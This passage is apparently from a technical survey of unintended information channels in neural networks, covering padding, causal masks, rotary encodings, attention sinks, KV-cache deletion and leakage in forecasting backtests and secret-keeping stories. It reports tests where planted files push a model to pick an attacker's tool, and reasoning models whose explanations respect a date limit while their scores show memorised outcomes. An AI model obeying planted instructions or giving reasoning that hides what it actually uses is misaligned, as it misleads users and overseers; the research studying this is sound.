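To find out which padding leaks the most position information, Islam and colleagues trained a five-layer VGG with each type of padding and applied the left-to-right read-out to its last layer. Zero padding scored 0.406. Circular padding, which takes its values from the opposite side of the image, scored 0.296. Repeating the edge pixels scored 0.218, reflection 0.212 and no padding 0.204. They suggest circular padding comes second because opposite sides of a photograph rarely match, which leaves a visible seam at the border.

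This ranking is uncertain because Lin and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of architecture and padding, and the read-out scores often varied by 0.1 to 0.2 between runs, more than most of the differences between padding types. Their read-out averaged only 0.142 on a trained VGG-19 with zero padding, whereas the 2020 study reported 0.814 for VGG16 with the same target, a bright spot in the centre. A low score may therefore mean only that the read-out trained badly. The near-perfect scores on plain images are harder to dismiss, because an unpadded convolution cannot turn uniform values into a gradient.

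Lin and colleagues measured the effect of padding without using a read-out. They cut crops from 480 large satellite images and ran each crop through a network twice, once with padding around it and once with the real surrounding scene. The effect of padding is the average difference in the network's internal values between the two runs.

Before VGG-19 was trained, this mark was at most 0.07 times the normal variation in those values. After training, it was 1.15 to 1.25 times that variation for every type of padding, including one that filled the border with random values. Much of the increase came within the first ten passes through the training data. The measure includes any effect of padding, whether or not the network uses it to locate things. But the results suggest that a designer can't close this channel just by changing what fills the border.

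### Position after global pooling

Global pooling reduces each channel to one number, which removes the spatial grid. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* that position can still be encoded in which channels are active. For example, if a channel responds only to objects on the left, its average over the whole image is high when an object is on the left.

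They placed small photographs in one cell of a grid and trained a network to name the cell directly from the pooled values. It was 100% accurate on 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 grids. When they trained a version that shuffled the channels at random after pooling, accuracy with zero padding fell to 79%, 38% and 21% respectively. Accuracy at recognising the object in the photograph fell much less, from 82.6% to 73.6% on the smallest grid.

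That network had been trained to report location, so Islam and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary one uses such channels. They ranked the 2,048 channels of a DeepLabv3 trained on street scenes by how much their pooled values changed when the image was flipped left to right. Switching off the top 500 lowered the network's segmentation score from 74.0% to 64.7%, while switching off 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. Flipping an image also mirrors the shapes in it, so some of these channels might respond to shape rather than position. Islam and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and got a similar result.

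Training can make a classifier less sensitive to position. The same study added a penalty whenever two shifted crops of one image produced different pooled values. On a dataset with 100 classes, this raised how often the network gave the same answer to shifted images from 70.1% to 85.6%, with no loss of accuracy. Biscione and Bowers (2020), in *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found that even without such a penalty, networks became almost fully insensitive to position after training on objects that appeared all over the image, though later training on other data sometimes undid this.

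### Recent work on image generators

Zero padding is still the most common choice, according to *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026), which simulates changes in a metal. To match the physics, its network uses circular padding at the sides, zeros at the top, where the simulated quantities should be near zero, and repeated edge values at the bottom, where the metal continues.

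Padding also affects the output of diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived a formula that predicts the images made by small diffusion models built only from convolutions. The formula moves each pixel towards the centres of training patches that resemble its surroundings. Without information about position, those patches could come from anywhere in the training images. With zero padding, the zeros in a pixel's window indicate that it is near an edge, so the formula matches edge pixels only with edge patches and corner pixels only with corner patches. With this rule, its predictions explained 90% to 96% of the variation in a typical image from a ResNet, depending on the dataset.

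Kamb and Ganguli also trained a model on handwritten digits with circular padding. The model's images looked more like textures and less like digits in a definite place.

How much positional information a model used depended on the data and the architecture. For small face images, a formula that gives every pixel its exact location predicted a U-Net's output better than one that gives only nearness to the border. Exact location is useful there because eyes and mouths are in similar places throughout the dataset. The U-Net apparently did not work out exact locations on the other three datasets, although it could have. The ResNet could not do so at any single step, because each of its outputs depends on at most 17×17 pixels of a 32×32 image, and near the centre that window does not reach the border.

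## Probing experiments on causal masks and attention sinks

Transformers have no zero padding to mark an edge, but the causal mask can reveal position in a similar way. The mask completely blocks the content of later tokens, but the number of tokens it leaves visible is different at every position.

Count positions from zero and suppose every permitted token gets the same score. The query at position $i$ then spreads its attention evenly over $i+1$ tokens. If the first token carries the value 1 and all the others carry 0, the output is

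$$\frac{1}{i+1}\cdot 1+\frac{i}{i+1}\cdot 0=\frac{1}{i+1}.$$

With the causal mask, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so each output determines its position exactly. Without the mask, every query would average over all $T$ tokens and every output would be $1/T$, which gives the length of the text but not the position of the query. Many language models can recognise the first token because the same special start token is put before every text.

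The signal is strong only near the beginning. The outputs at positions 0 and 1 differ by one half, while those at positions 999 and 1,000 differ by about one millionth.

### Language models without position encodings

Attention without a mask ignores word order, because shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs. Designers usually add a positional encoding to fix this. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) compared models without positional encodings to models with one of three common types: a learned vector for each position, a fixed pattern of sine waves, or ALiBi, which lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance from the query. They then repeated the comparison with models that have no causal mask and learn by filling in blanked-out words.

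The scores are perplexities, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Lower is better. The two columns come from different tasks, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Position encoding | With causal mask | Without causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sine waves | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

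Leaving out the positional encoding barely hurts models with the causal mask, but models without the mask then fail to train. The masked models in the table have 1.3 billion parameters, and the one without an encoding is 0.17 behind the one with a sinusoidal encoding. At a tenth of that size, the gap was 0.66.

To test whether the masked model had inferred token positions, Haviv and colleagues trained a small probe on each layer to predict which of 1,024 positions a token occupied. The probe did no better than chance at the first layer, but it could predict approximate positions within four layers. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as it was on the model with learned position vectors. It was most accurate near the start of the text, as the $1/(i+1)$ example would suggest.

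They also tested whether the model uses this information by shuffling everything before a chosen token. The model's loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model clearly depends on word order, but the test doesn't show that it depends on absolute position, because shuffling also changes which words are next to each other.

### What kind of position signal the mask creates

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the model counts how many tokens it can attend to. The right weights make this possible. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) cites a 2023 proof that the first attention layer can recover every position exactly. But models develop this ability slowly during training. In the same paper's comparison, a model without positional encodings had a higher loss than one with them throughout a 16-billion-token training run.

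Besides counting, a model could use the similarity between tokens' vectors as a signal of position. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point out that neighbouring tokens average over nearly the same set of earlier tokens, so their vectors come out similar. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had the more similar vector, which would happen about half the time by chance. In untrained networks given strings of digits to reverse, the figure rose from 49% before the first attention layer to 97% after it. The pattern did not appear in networks without a causal mask.

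An earlier theory held that the spread of a vector's values encodes position, since the spread shrinks as the vector averages over more tokens. In almost every layer of trained networks, probes given similarities between vectors predicted position better than probes given the spread. Zuo and colleagues think neither signal fully explains how their networks perfectly solved tasks that depend on position.

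Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, proved that the mask can favour nearby tokens even in a network with no learned weights. In the simplest case, the token vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. After one layer of masked attention with a residual link, the dot product between the vectors at position $i$ and any earlier position $j$ is $2/(e+i)$, where $e$ is Euler's number. This does not depend on $j$. But the network rescales every vector to length 1 before the next layer, so the score there is

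$$\frac{2}{e+i}\cdot\frac{1}{h_i\,h_j},$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the lengths before rescaling. The first token attends only to itself, so the residual link doubles its vector to length 2. Later tokens average over more unrelated vectors, which makes the result shorter. The second token has length 1.75 and the tenth 1.26. Dividing by a smaller length gives a higher score, so each query favours the tokens closest to it.

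Across many layers, the mask also has an opposite effect. If three tokens spread their attention evenly and there is no residual connection, each contributes a third of the last token's vector after one layer. After two layers the shares are 61%, 28% and 11%, and after three they are 79%, 18% and 4%. The first token's share grows because it contributes both directly and through every token in between. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that, in a network made only of attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as depth grows.

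The same paper tests whether this amounts to a full position code. Small two-layer networks received eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a query. In training, the match was always the first or last item, with equal probability. Networks with sine-wave or rotary encodings learned to favour both ends. Networks with only the causal mask learned to favour the first item but not the last, which suggests that the mask biases networks towards early tokens but does not provide a full position code.

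This result conflicts less with the probing results than it may seem to, because Haviv and colleagues showed that a probe can extract approximate positions from a large trained model, while this experiment tested what a tiny network could learn to use.

The bias towards the first token is also weaker in real models than the theorem implies. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the residual connection to the theory. In this version, the first token dominates only if the total amount of mixing grows without limit as layers are added. The paper compares both theories' predictions with the measured influence of each input token in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.09 for the new one. Early and recent tokens usually had more influence than those in the middle.

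In some designs, absolute position seems to stay hidden. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies hybrid models that alternate between layers limited to a short window of recent text and layers that attend to the whole text without a position encoding. Kimi K3, a recent large model, has a related design. The paper cites an earlier study in which probes could read absolute position from models with only whole-text layers but not from hybrids. The probes' success on the first kind of model makes it less likely that they failed on hybrids because they were too weak.

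Information about relative distance still gets through. With a window of 64 tokens, the averages at two neighbouring positions have 63 tokens in common, and those at positions further apart share fewer. Dawes and colleagues found that the whole-text layers learned to use the resulting similarity to favour recent tokens. This signal did not fade in longer texts, unlike the signal from the causal mask alone. With only the causal mask, a layer averages over everything so far, so positions 990 and 1,000 share 99% of their tokens and are hard to tell apart.

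### The leak through rotary encodings

Many current language models use rotary encodings, which are meant to reveal only the distance between two tokens. The model rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Suppose the angle is 10° per position. A query at position 50 turns by 500° and a key at position 47 by 470°, a difference of 30°. At positions 100 and 97, the difference is again 30°. The dot product of two vectors depends on the angle between them, so for a query $q$ and key $k$,

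$$\langle R(i)\,q,\; R(j)\,k\rangle = q^{\top} R(j-i)\,k,$$

where $R(i)$ is the rotation at position $i$. Real models rotate many pairs of numbers at different speeds, but the same rule applies to each pair.

The rule covers only the scores, and the softmax then divides by a sum. If the score depends only on distance, as some function $f(i-j)$, the weight is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{e^{f(0)}+e^{f(1)}+\cdots+e^{f(i)}}.$$

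The numerator of this fraction depends only on distance, but the denominator has $i+1$ terms and so varies with absolute position. When $f$ is zero everywhere, the denominator is exactly $i+1$, as in the first example. When scores fall quickly with distance, the denominator soon levels off as $i$ grows, and the signal about absolute position fades.

Position can also enter $q$ and $k$ before the rotation. The model computes both from the residual stream, and if earlier layers have already written positional information there, the rotation will not remove it.

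Kim and colleagues looked for such a leak in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the attention scores over 1,000 texts and subtracted the average for each distance. If the scores depended only on distance, nothing systematic would remain. A pattern that depended on absolute position remained in every layer they examined closely except the first. Its magnitude reached about 1, while the scores typically ranged up to about 10.

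Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tried to separate the two sources. A transformer layer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads. For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of positions and fitted two formulas to the scores. The baseline formula has one free number for every distance, so it captures anything that distance can explain. The full formula adds the absolute positions of the query and key. The leak is the extra share of variation that the full formula explains:

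$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}}-R^2_{\text{base}}.$$

The experiment tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The average leak was between 0.014 and 0.018 in the three main models, and the highest leak for a single head in any model was 0.24. In Llama, random tokens gave nearly the same average as real text, so the leak does not depend on what the text is about. The leak was by far the largest in the first five positions and was small after the first 25.

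To separate the leak's two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained models. Without the mask, every query has the same number of terms in its denominator, so they attributed the remaining leak to the residual stream and the reduction to the mask. In the first five positions, the mask accounted for 80% of the leak in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral.

These shares change considerably with the method of averaging:

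| Model | Mask's share, first five positions | Mask's share, whole text | Mask's share, averaged layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80% | 91% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62% | 64% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 88% | 34% |

The mask is the main source in Qwen by every method, but in Mistral the main source depends on the method used. Ruscio and colleagues link the differences between models to their position encodings and attention windows, although the models also differ in many other ways.

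The split also assumes that the two parts simply add up:

$$\Delta R^2_{\text{total}}=\Delta R^2_{\text{mask}}+\Delta R^2_{\text{residual}}.$$

Removing the mask changes every vector in a network trained with it, so the residual part may not stay the same. Ruscio and colleagues assume only that it stays roughly the same. As an indirect check, they disabled the rotary encoding in two ways, by removing the rotations and by scrambling their speeds. They expected both to raise the leak by the same factor. The factors were close in Llama (2.9 and 2.7) and Mistral (both 2.1) but less so in Qwen (3.2 and 2.4).

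It is also hard to attribute the first part to the denominator, because the formulas describe scores from before the softmax, when that layer's denominator has had no effect. Denominators in earlier layers can influence these scores only by changing the residual stream. The "mask" share therefore measures whatever disappears when the mask is removed and does not measure the denominator directly.

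Part of the residual leak comes from the first token. Under the causal mask, this token attends only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on the token itself. In Llama and Mistral, the start token's vector was identical across eight different texts. It was also about 14 times as long as a typical vector, which makes it easy to identify as a reference point. Replacing the start token's initial vector with that of a random token removed 40% of Llama's residual leak in the first five positions. However, this test removed the causal mask, so the first token could also attend to the rest of the text.

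No single component seems to hold the remainder. Deleting the direction in the residual stream that best predicts position reduced the leak in a smaller Llama model by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. A designer can't fix the leak by removing a few heads. It is also unclear how much a fix would matter, because Ruscio and colleagues did not measure how the leak affects the models' output.

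### Whether attention sinks carry content

The first token is usually an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token can receive the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. The usual explanation is that when nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere harmless. If a sink contained withheld information, the leak would be serious, since nearly every later token reads from it.

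The causal mask prevents a sink at the first position from containing any information about the text after it, because that position never attends to later tokens. Sinks at later positions can still contain information from the tokens before them. In image transformers, which have no causal mask, a sink at any position can gather information from the whole image.

Ruscio and colleagues tested for content by training probes to identify which of four topics a passage was about. In Qwen, probes at the positions that drew the most attention were 22% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. In Mistral, the position where probes were most accurate, at 42%, drew less than half a percent of attention.

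With only 64 passages, this test is noisy. The start token's vector is the same for every passage, so it cannot contain information about the topic, yet the probe scored 31% on it in Llama and 34% in Mistral. Scores in that range are therefore not evidence of content, and the test could miss a small amount of real content.

Moving the start token from position 0 to position 8 moved the sink with it, and the token then drew over 90% of attention in both Llama and Mistral. This suggests that the sink depends more on the token than on its position. The move also provides a better test of leakage, because the token can attend to real text at position 8. The probe scored 37% there in Llama and 34% in Mistral, close to its scores on the uninformative vector.

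An attention sink can pass information about its own word to later tokens. Qwen does not add a start token, so its sink is whatever word comes first. Ruscio and colleagues ran 300 prompts that differed only in that word and examined the heads that attend to it most. In two heads, the identity of the word explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output. This does not violate the causal mask, which allows later tokens to read the first word.

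How much a sink transmits depends on its value vector, because a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. If the sink's value vector is near zero, the head outputs almost nothing even when all its attention is on the sink. *SinkRouter* (2026) reports that start tokens in language models have very small value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that only sinks with large value vectors have much effect on other tokens.

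In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish sinks that do nothing from sinks that broadcast. A do-nothing sink has a value vector near zero, which lets a head skip its update. A broadcast sink has a value vector of normal size and adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. They trained small networks on two tasks to show that both can arise. A head that had to output zero for some tokens and copy others learned a sink with a value near zero. In the other task, a network had to add a transformed copy of one token to all the others, and it learned a broadcast sink that carried that token's content.

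They found both kinds in large pretrained image transformers and tested them by changing the sinks' values. Setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero barely affected the final representation of the image, while doing the same to a broadcast sink changed it substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image's broadcast sink had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. Most of what these sinks broadcast is therefore the same for every image, and only a small part could be private content.

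Language models also have sinks later in the text, where the causal mask would let them take in information from earlier tokens. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found them in six of the model families they examined, including several versions of Qwen. These sinks form in the middle layers, at any position, usually on words with little meaning. In one 14-billion-parameter model, sink tokens more than a thousand positions into the text behaved normally until layer 22, which turned their vectors in almost exactly the same direction as the first token's. Vectors that point in nearly the same direction have little room to carry different content, although Wong and colleagues did not probe these vectors for content.

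*Attention Sinks* (2025) gives more reason for concern. It describes later sinks that sort tokens into groups. Tokens that attend to the same sink receive the same mark, and the grouping is still visible in deeper layers. Which tokens become sinks depends on the text, so the marks carry some information about the text.

A small vector can also have a large effect. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) examines models that process sound and video as well as text. The sinks' key vectors in these models are close to zero, but removing the largest component of those keys greatly reduced attention to the sinks and made the models worse at their tasks. Even tokens with no useful content can be hard to remove, because they keep the softmax denominator at the size the model was trained with. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*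 (2026) finds that the first few dozen tokens of a document do this in addition to the sink.

An attention sink that normally carries no information can still serve as a channel if someone writes to it. *SinkTrack* (2026) adds information about the context to the start token so that the model keeps attending to it while generating text. The causal mask would otherwise prevent that information from reaching the start token. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) reports a link between attention sinks and the return of knowledge that developers had tried to make a model unlearn.

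## Experiments that block information after the model has taken it in

The causal mask withholds text that a model has not yet read, but designers sometimes need to withhold something it has already read. For example, an assistant may load a web page before its operator learns that the page is out of date or contains instructions planted by an attacker.

### Deleting a passage from the KV cache

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer stores every token's key and value in the KV cache. Later tokens attend to these entries, so the model does not reprocess the whole prompt for every new word. Deleting a passage's entries stops later tokens from attending to the passage directly.

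The passage can still influence the model through the tokens that followed it, because they attended to it before the deletion. If tokens 4 to 6 of a ten-token prompt are deleted, the cache entries for tokens 1 to 3 stay valid, since the causal mask kept those tokens from attending to later ones. The entries for tokens 7 to 10 are contaminated in every layer after the first. First-layer keys and values depend only on each token and its position, but attention in that layer added information from tokens 4 to 6 to the residual streams of tokens 7 to 10, and every later layer computed its keys and values from those streams.

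The exact fix is to keep entries 1 to 3 and rerun the model on tokens 7 to 10. The amount of computation this takes depends mainly on how much text follows the passage. Removing 100 tokens near the start of a 32,000-token text requires reprocessing almost all of it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, compared this cure with cheaper ones. In one test, they hid two sentences in long, unrelated text. Both gave a "magic number" for the same key, but the numbers differed. After the model had read everything, the researchers erased the earlier sentence and asked for the number. Only the number from the remaining sentence counted as correct. In another test, they erased a misleading passage from a long document and asked a question about the document. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

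| Method | Number, 1,000 tokens | Number, 32,000 tokens | Document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything after the passage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the entries and close the gap | 0% | 3% | 78.9% |
| Tell the model to ignore the passage | 5% | 51% | 64.4% |
| Recompute the first 15% after the passage | 22% | 29% | 86.5% |
| KVEraser | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |

KVEraser leaves the contaminated entries in place. A small trained add-on writes new keys and values into the deleted positions to steer the model towards the answers it would have given without reading the passage. In tests with another model, Qwen3-8B, KVEraser took 30% longer on 32,000 tokens than on 1,000, while the time for full recomputation rose 17.6-fold.

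When Li and colleagues inspected Qwen3-8B's errors after simple deletion, they found that the model had often given the right number along with others that matched neither sentence. Deletion therefore seems to have scored near zero because it damaged the cache, not because the model kept repeating the deleted number. When the model was instead told to ignore the sentence, it increasingly gave both numbers as the text grew longer. That instruction quoted the deleted sentence, so it also put the number back into the prompt.

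The document questions are better evidence that a deleted passage still has influence. Qwen3-8B gave an answer based on the misleading passage in about 20% of 822 questions after simple deletion, 47% when told to ignore the passage and 6% with KVEraser. In a third test, a planted file told the model to choose an attacker's software tool instead of the right one. Here, deleting the file's entries worked less well than telling the model to disregard the file. The model still chose the attacker's tool in 53 of 100 cases after simple deletion, 38 when told to disregard the file and 14 with KVEraser.

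Deleting cache entries can prevent exact recall. In *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), removing 60% of the answer tokens from the cache at every layer left four models unable to retrieve any of the answers. An exact answer is apparently harder to recover from later cache entries than a passage's general effect.

Full recomputation is safer for privacy. Li and colleagues trained KVEraser to produce the right answers, and they acknowledge that later cache entries still reflect the deleted passage. KVEraser also computes its replacement entries from that passage. Someone with access to the cache might therefore be able to extract the deleted information, although Li and colleagues did not test this with probes.

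### Cutting access to an image

Vision-language models turn an image into tokens and store their keys and values in the same cache as those of the text. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) studied how long a model needs the image's entries. They blocked attention to the image from a chosen point onwards, kept everything the model had already computed, and measured how far accuracy fell. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The model had a chance to copy what it needed from the image before the block began, which a model that never receives the image does not have.

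When the model answered immediately, blocking access while it read the question lowered its accuracy, but blocking access afterwards made no observable difference. By then, the entries for the question apparently held enough information about the image.

When the model reasoned step by step, it needed the image for longer. On a task of counting coloured shapes, cutting access at the start of the answer lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points. Cutting access after 32 tokens lowered accuracy by about two-thirds as much as cutting it after the first token, while cutting it after 64 tokens had little effect. The researchers also gave the model the step-by-step instruction but forced it to answer at once. In that case, cutting access had no effect, so the instruction alone does not explain the difference.

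To help show what the model still needed, a follow-up task required it to name the quadrant containing, say, the only red triangle and then count the blue objects there. Its first answer did not include the other objects' colours. Cutting access before the model wrote those colours lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, but cutting it after the model had written enough to determine the count had no effect on overall accuracy. Supplying the colours as text also protected accuracy, while text of equal length that gave only the shapes did not.

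Blocking attention might simply disrupt the model, so Osaka and colleagues also replaced the image's cached entries with those of a recoloured image that had a different correct count. This shifted the model's answers towards the new count only when the replacement was made before the model had written the colours. The model was therefore still using colour information from the image's entries until it wrote the colours.

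The model also kept information about the image outside the text it wrote. In another experiment, the researchers had the model continue from the same 64 opening tokens under two conditions, then cut its access to the image. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the model had been able to attend to the image while reading the question, and from 80% to 66% when it had not. Since the visible text was identical, the model in the first condition probably had useful image information in its internal values, although the experiment does not identify which ones.

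If cutting access doesn't lower accuracy, a designer still cannot conclude that the information is gone, because the model may already have copied it. The exact timing is also uncertain, because the tests before and after the model wrote the colours were run only on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with artificial images. A second model, InternVL3-14B, gave similar results in some other tests, but not all.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

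Telling a model to ignore information doesn't block its access to that information, so this method relies on the model to comply. Forecasting tests often use such instructions. Ideally, testers would ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, but that can take years. Backtesting is faster because testers ask about past events as though they had not happened yet. But a recent model may have learned the outcomes in training, so testers tell it to use only what was known before a certain date.

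In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions came before every model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ended, and the rest came after every model's cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

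Even with the instruction, the models kept 52% of their advantage on the older questions. If the instruction had worked, they should have done about equally well on both sets. It removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on geopolitical ones, perhaps because the training data contained more about elections and wars.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. When asked to reason step by step, the three models trained specifically for reasoning produced explanations that respected the date limit 98.8% of the time. Yet their Brier scores were 0.097 better on the older questions, compared with 0.067 better for the other six models.

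The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues made three checks. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, a much smaller difference. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models scored similarly on questions that neither could know about. Finally, each model's scores worsened sharply at its own training cutoff.

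Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, object to comparing scores from before and after a cutoff. A model knows more about the months around its cutoff, so it can forecast events from that period better without having seen the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after training, and four still did significantly better on the earlier ones, by up to 0.061. That is nearly as large as the advantage Li and colleagues found.

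The objection is weaker here, because a model told to use nothing after January 2023 should not benefit from background knowledge of 2024 either. The sharp change at each model's cutoff also suggests memorised outcomes, since background knowledge should fade gradually. The 52% figure is still only approximate, because even a model that fully followed the instruction might forecast events in 2025 less accurately than events later in 2023, and the human forecasters did not have to look that far ahead.

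A faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's Brier score. If a model without that memory would give a 40% chance to an event that happened, its score would be $(0.4-1)^2=0.36$. If the memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That drop is three-quarters of the improvement from perfect recall. In general, moving the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth achieves a fraction $w(2-w)$ of that improvement.

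Zhang and Stadie confirmed that small exposures matter by training two copies of a model on the same documents, but removing the outcomes from one copy's set. One document that gave the outcome improved the score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

Instructions to ignore information work better when a question asks about that information directly. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), three models changed their answers as instructed on about 82.5% of direct factual questions but only 19.2% of questions whose answers were indirectly affected by later events. For example, a model told to use only knowledge from 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

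Better prompts help a model keep to a date limit, though it still sometimes fails. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B restate its date limit and recall relevant dated facts before answering. Its success rate on questions about whether a historical event had happened rose from 72% to 89.5%.

### Other leaks in backtests

Even a model that has learned nothing about the outcomes can find them during the test. Many forecasting systems search the web with a filter that is supposed to exclude later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), Google's filter let through at least one page with major later information for 71% of questions, and pages that gave the answer for 41%. Some pages had been updated since publication, and others linked to newer articles. Forecasts based on the leaky pages had a Brier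 score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for those based on clean pages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds three defences to a date filter: a language model that checks results for leaks, date limits on other tools and a block on pages that state the outcome.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that removing every page published after the cutoff would not be enough, because today's search engines may rank old pages using what became important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

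The choice of questions can also reveal answers. For example, a test in 2025 might include an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already been resolved, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one published forecasting set were trivial for a forecaster who knew they had already been resolved.

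### Secret words in stories

Forecasting tests involve knowledge from training, but Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put the information in the prompt. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and chose which one matched a given word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a second version, they told the model writing the story to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the secret.

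| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

No story contained its secret word. The leak came through the subject matter. For example, when the word was "violin", one model described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

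Scores well below 50% also reveal the secret, because a reader who knows that the guesser is usually wrong can reverse its choices. Told to avoid "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. If the guesser's errors are equally common in both directions, an accuracy of $a$ gives

$$1+a\log_2 a+(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits about which of the two stories has the secret. Llama's 79.3% gives 0.26 bits. For GPT-5.4, the stronger instruction raised the figure from 0.02 to 0.57 bits. It did make the exact word harder to name, however. Across all seven models, guessers allowed up to 20 attempts named the word in 45 of 210 trials under the first instruction and 2 of 210 under the second.

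Avoiding the secret word can also create a pattern across several stories. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret word was "lighthouse".

Short jokes did not leak the secret word, with scores between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so a reader could not use it to tell those words apart. Longer jokes did leak in several models. The smaller Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, showed no detectable leak in their stories, while one with 70 billion parameters reached 84%. The secrets were single words in very short prompts, and Holtzman and West suggest that a longer prompt might hide them better.

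The instruction to keep the secret helped most models hide it. Without it, readers detected the secret 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models compared. For Opus, the rate was 78% with or without the instruction. Telling a model to concentrate on a decoy word helped further in some cases. For Llama, detection of the real secret fell to 51%, but readers could then detect the decoy 71% of the time.

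Leaving the secret word out of the prompt gives a stronger guarantee than any of these instructions. A story may still happen to fit the word, but changing the word cannot change the story, so noninterference holds however the model behaves. Knowledge from training is harder to leave out because developers must either filter the training data or try to remove the knowledge from the trained model.

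## Training runs in which networks found an unintended channel

Researchers have also found leaks without looking for them, when a training run went suspiciously well or its results looked odd. Several of these cases come from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by solving an invented task, called a pretext task. The task is useful only if solving it requires understanding the data, so designers try to withhold any clue that would allow an easier solution.

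### Batch normalization in contrastive learning

Batch normalization rescales each value $x$ by the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of its batch:

$$y=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},$$

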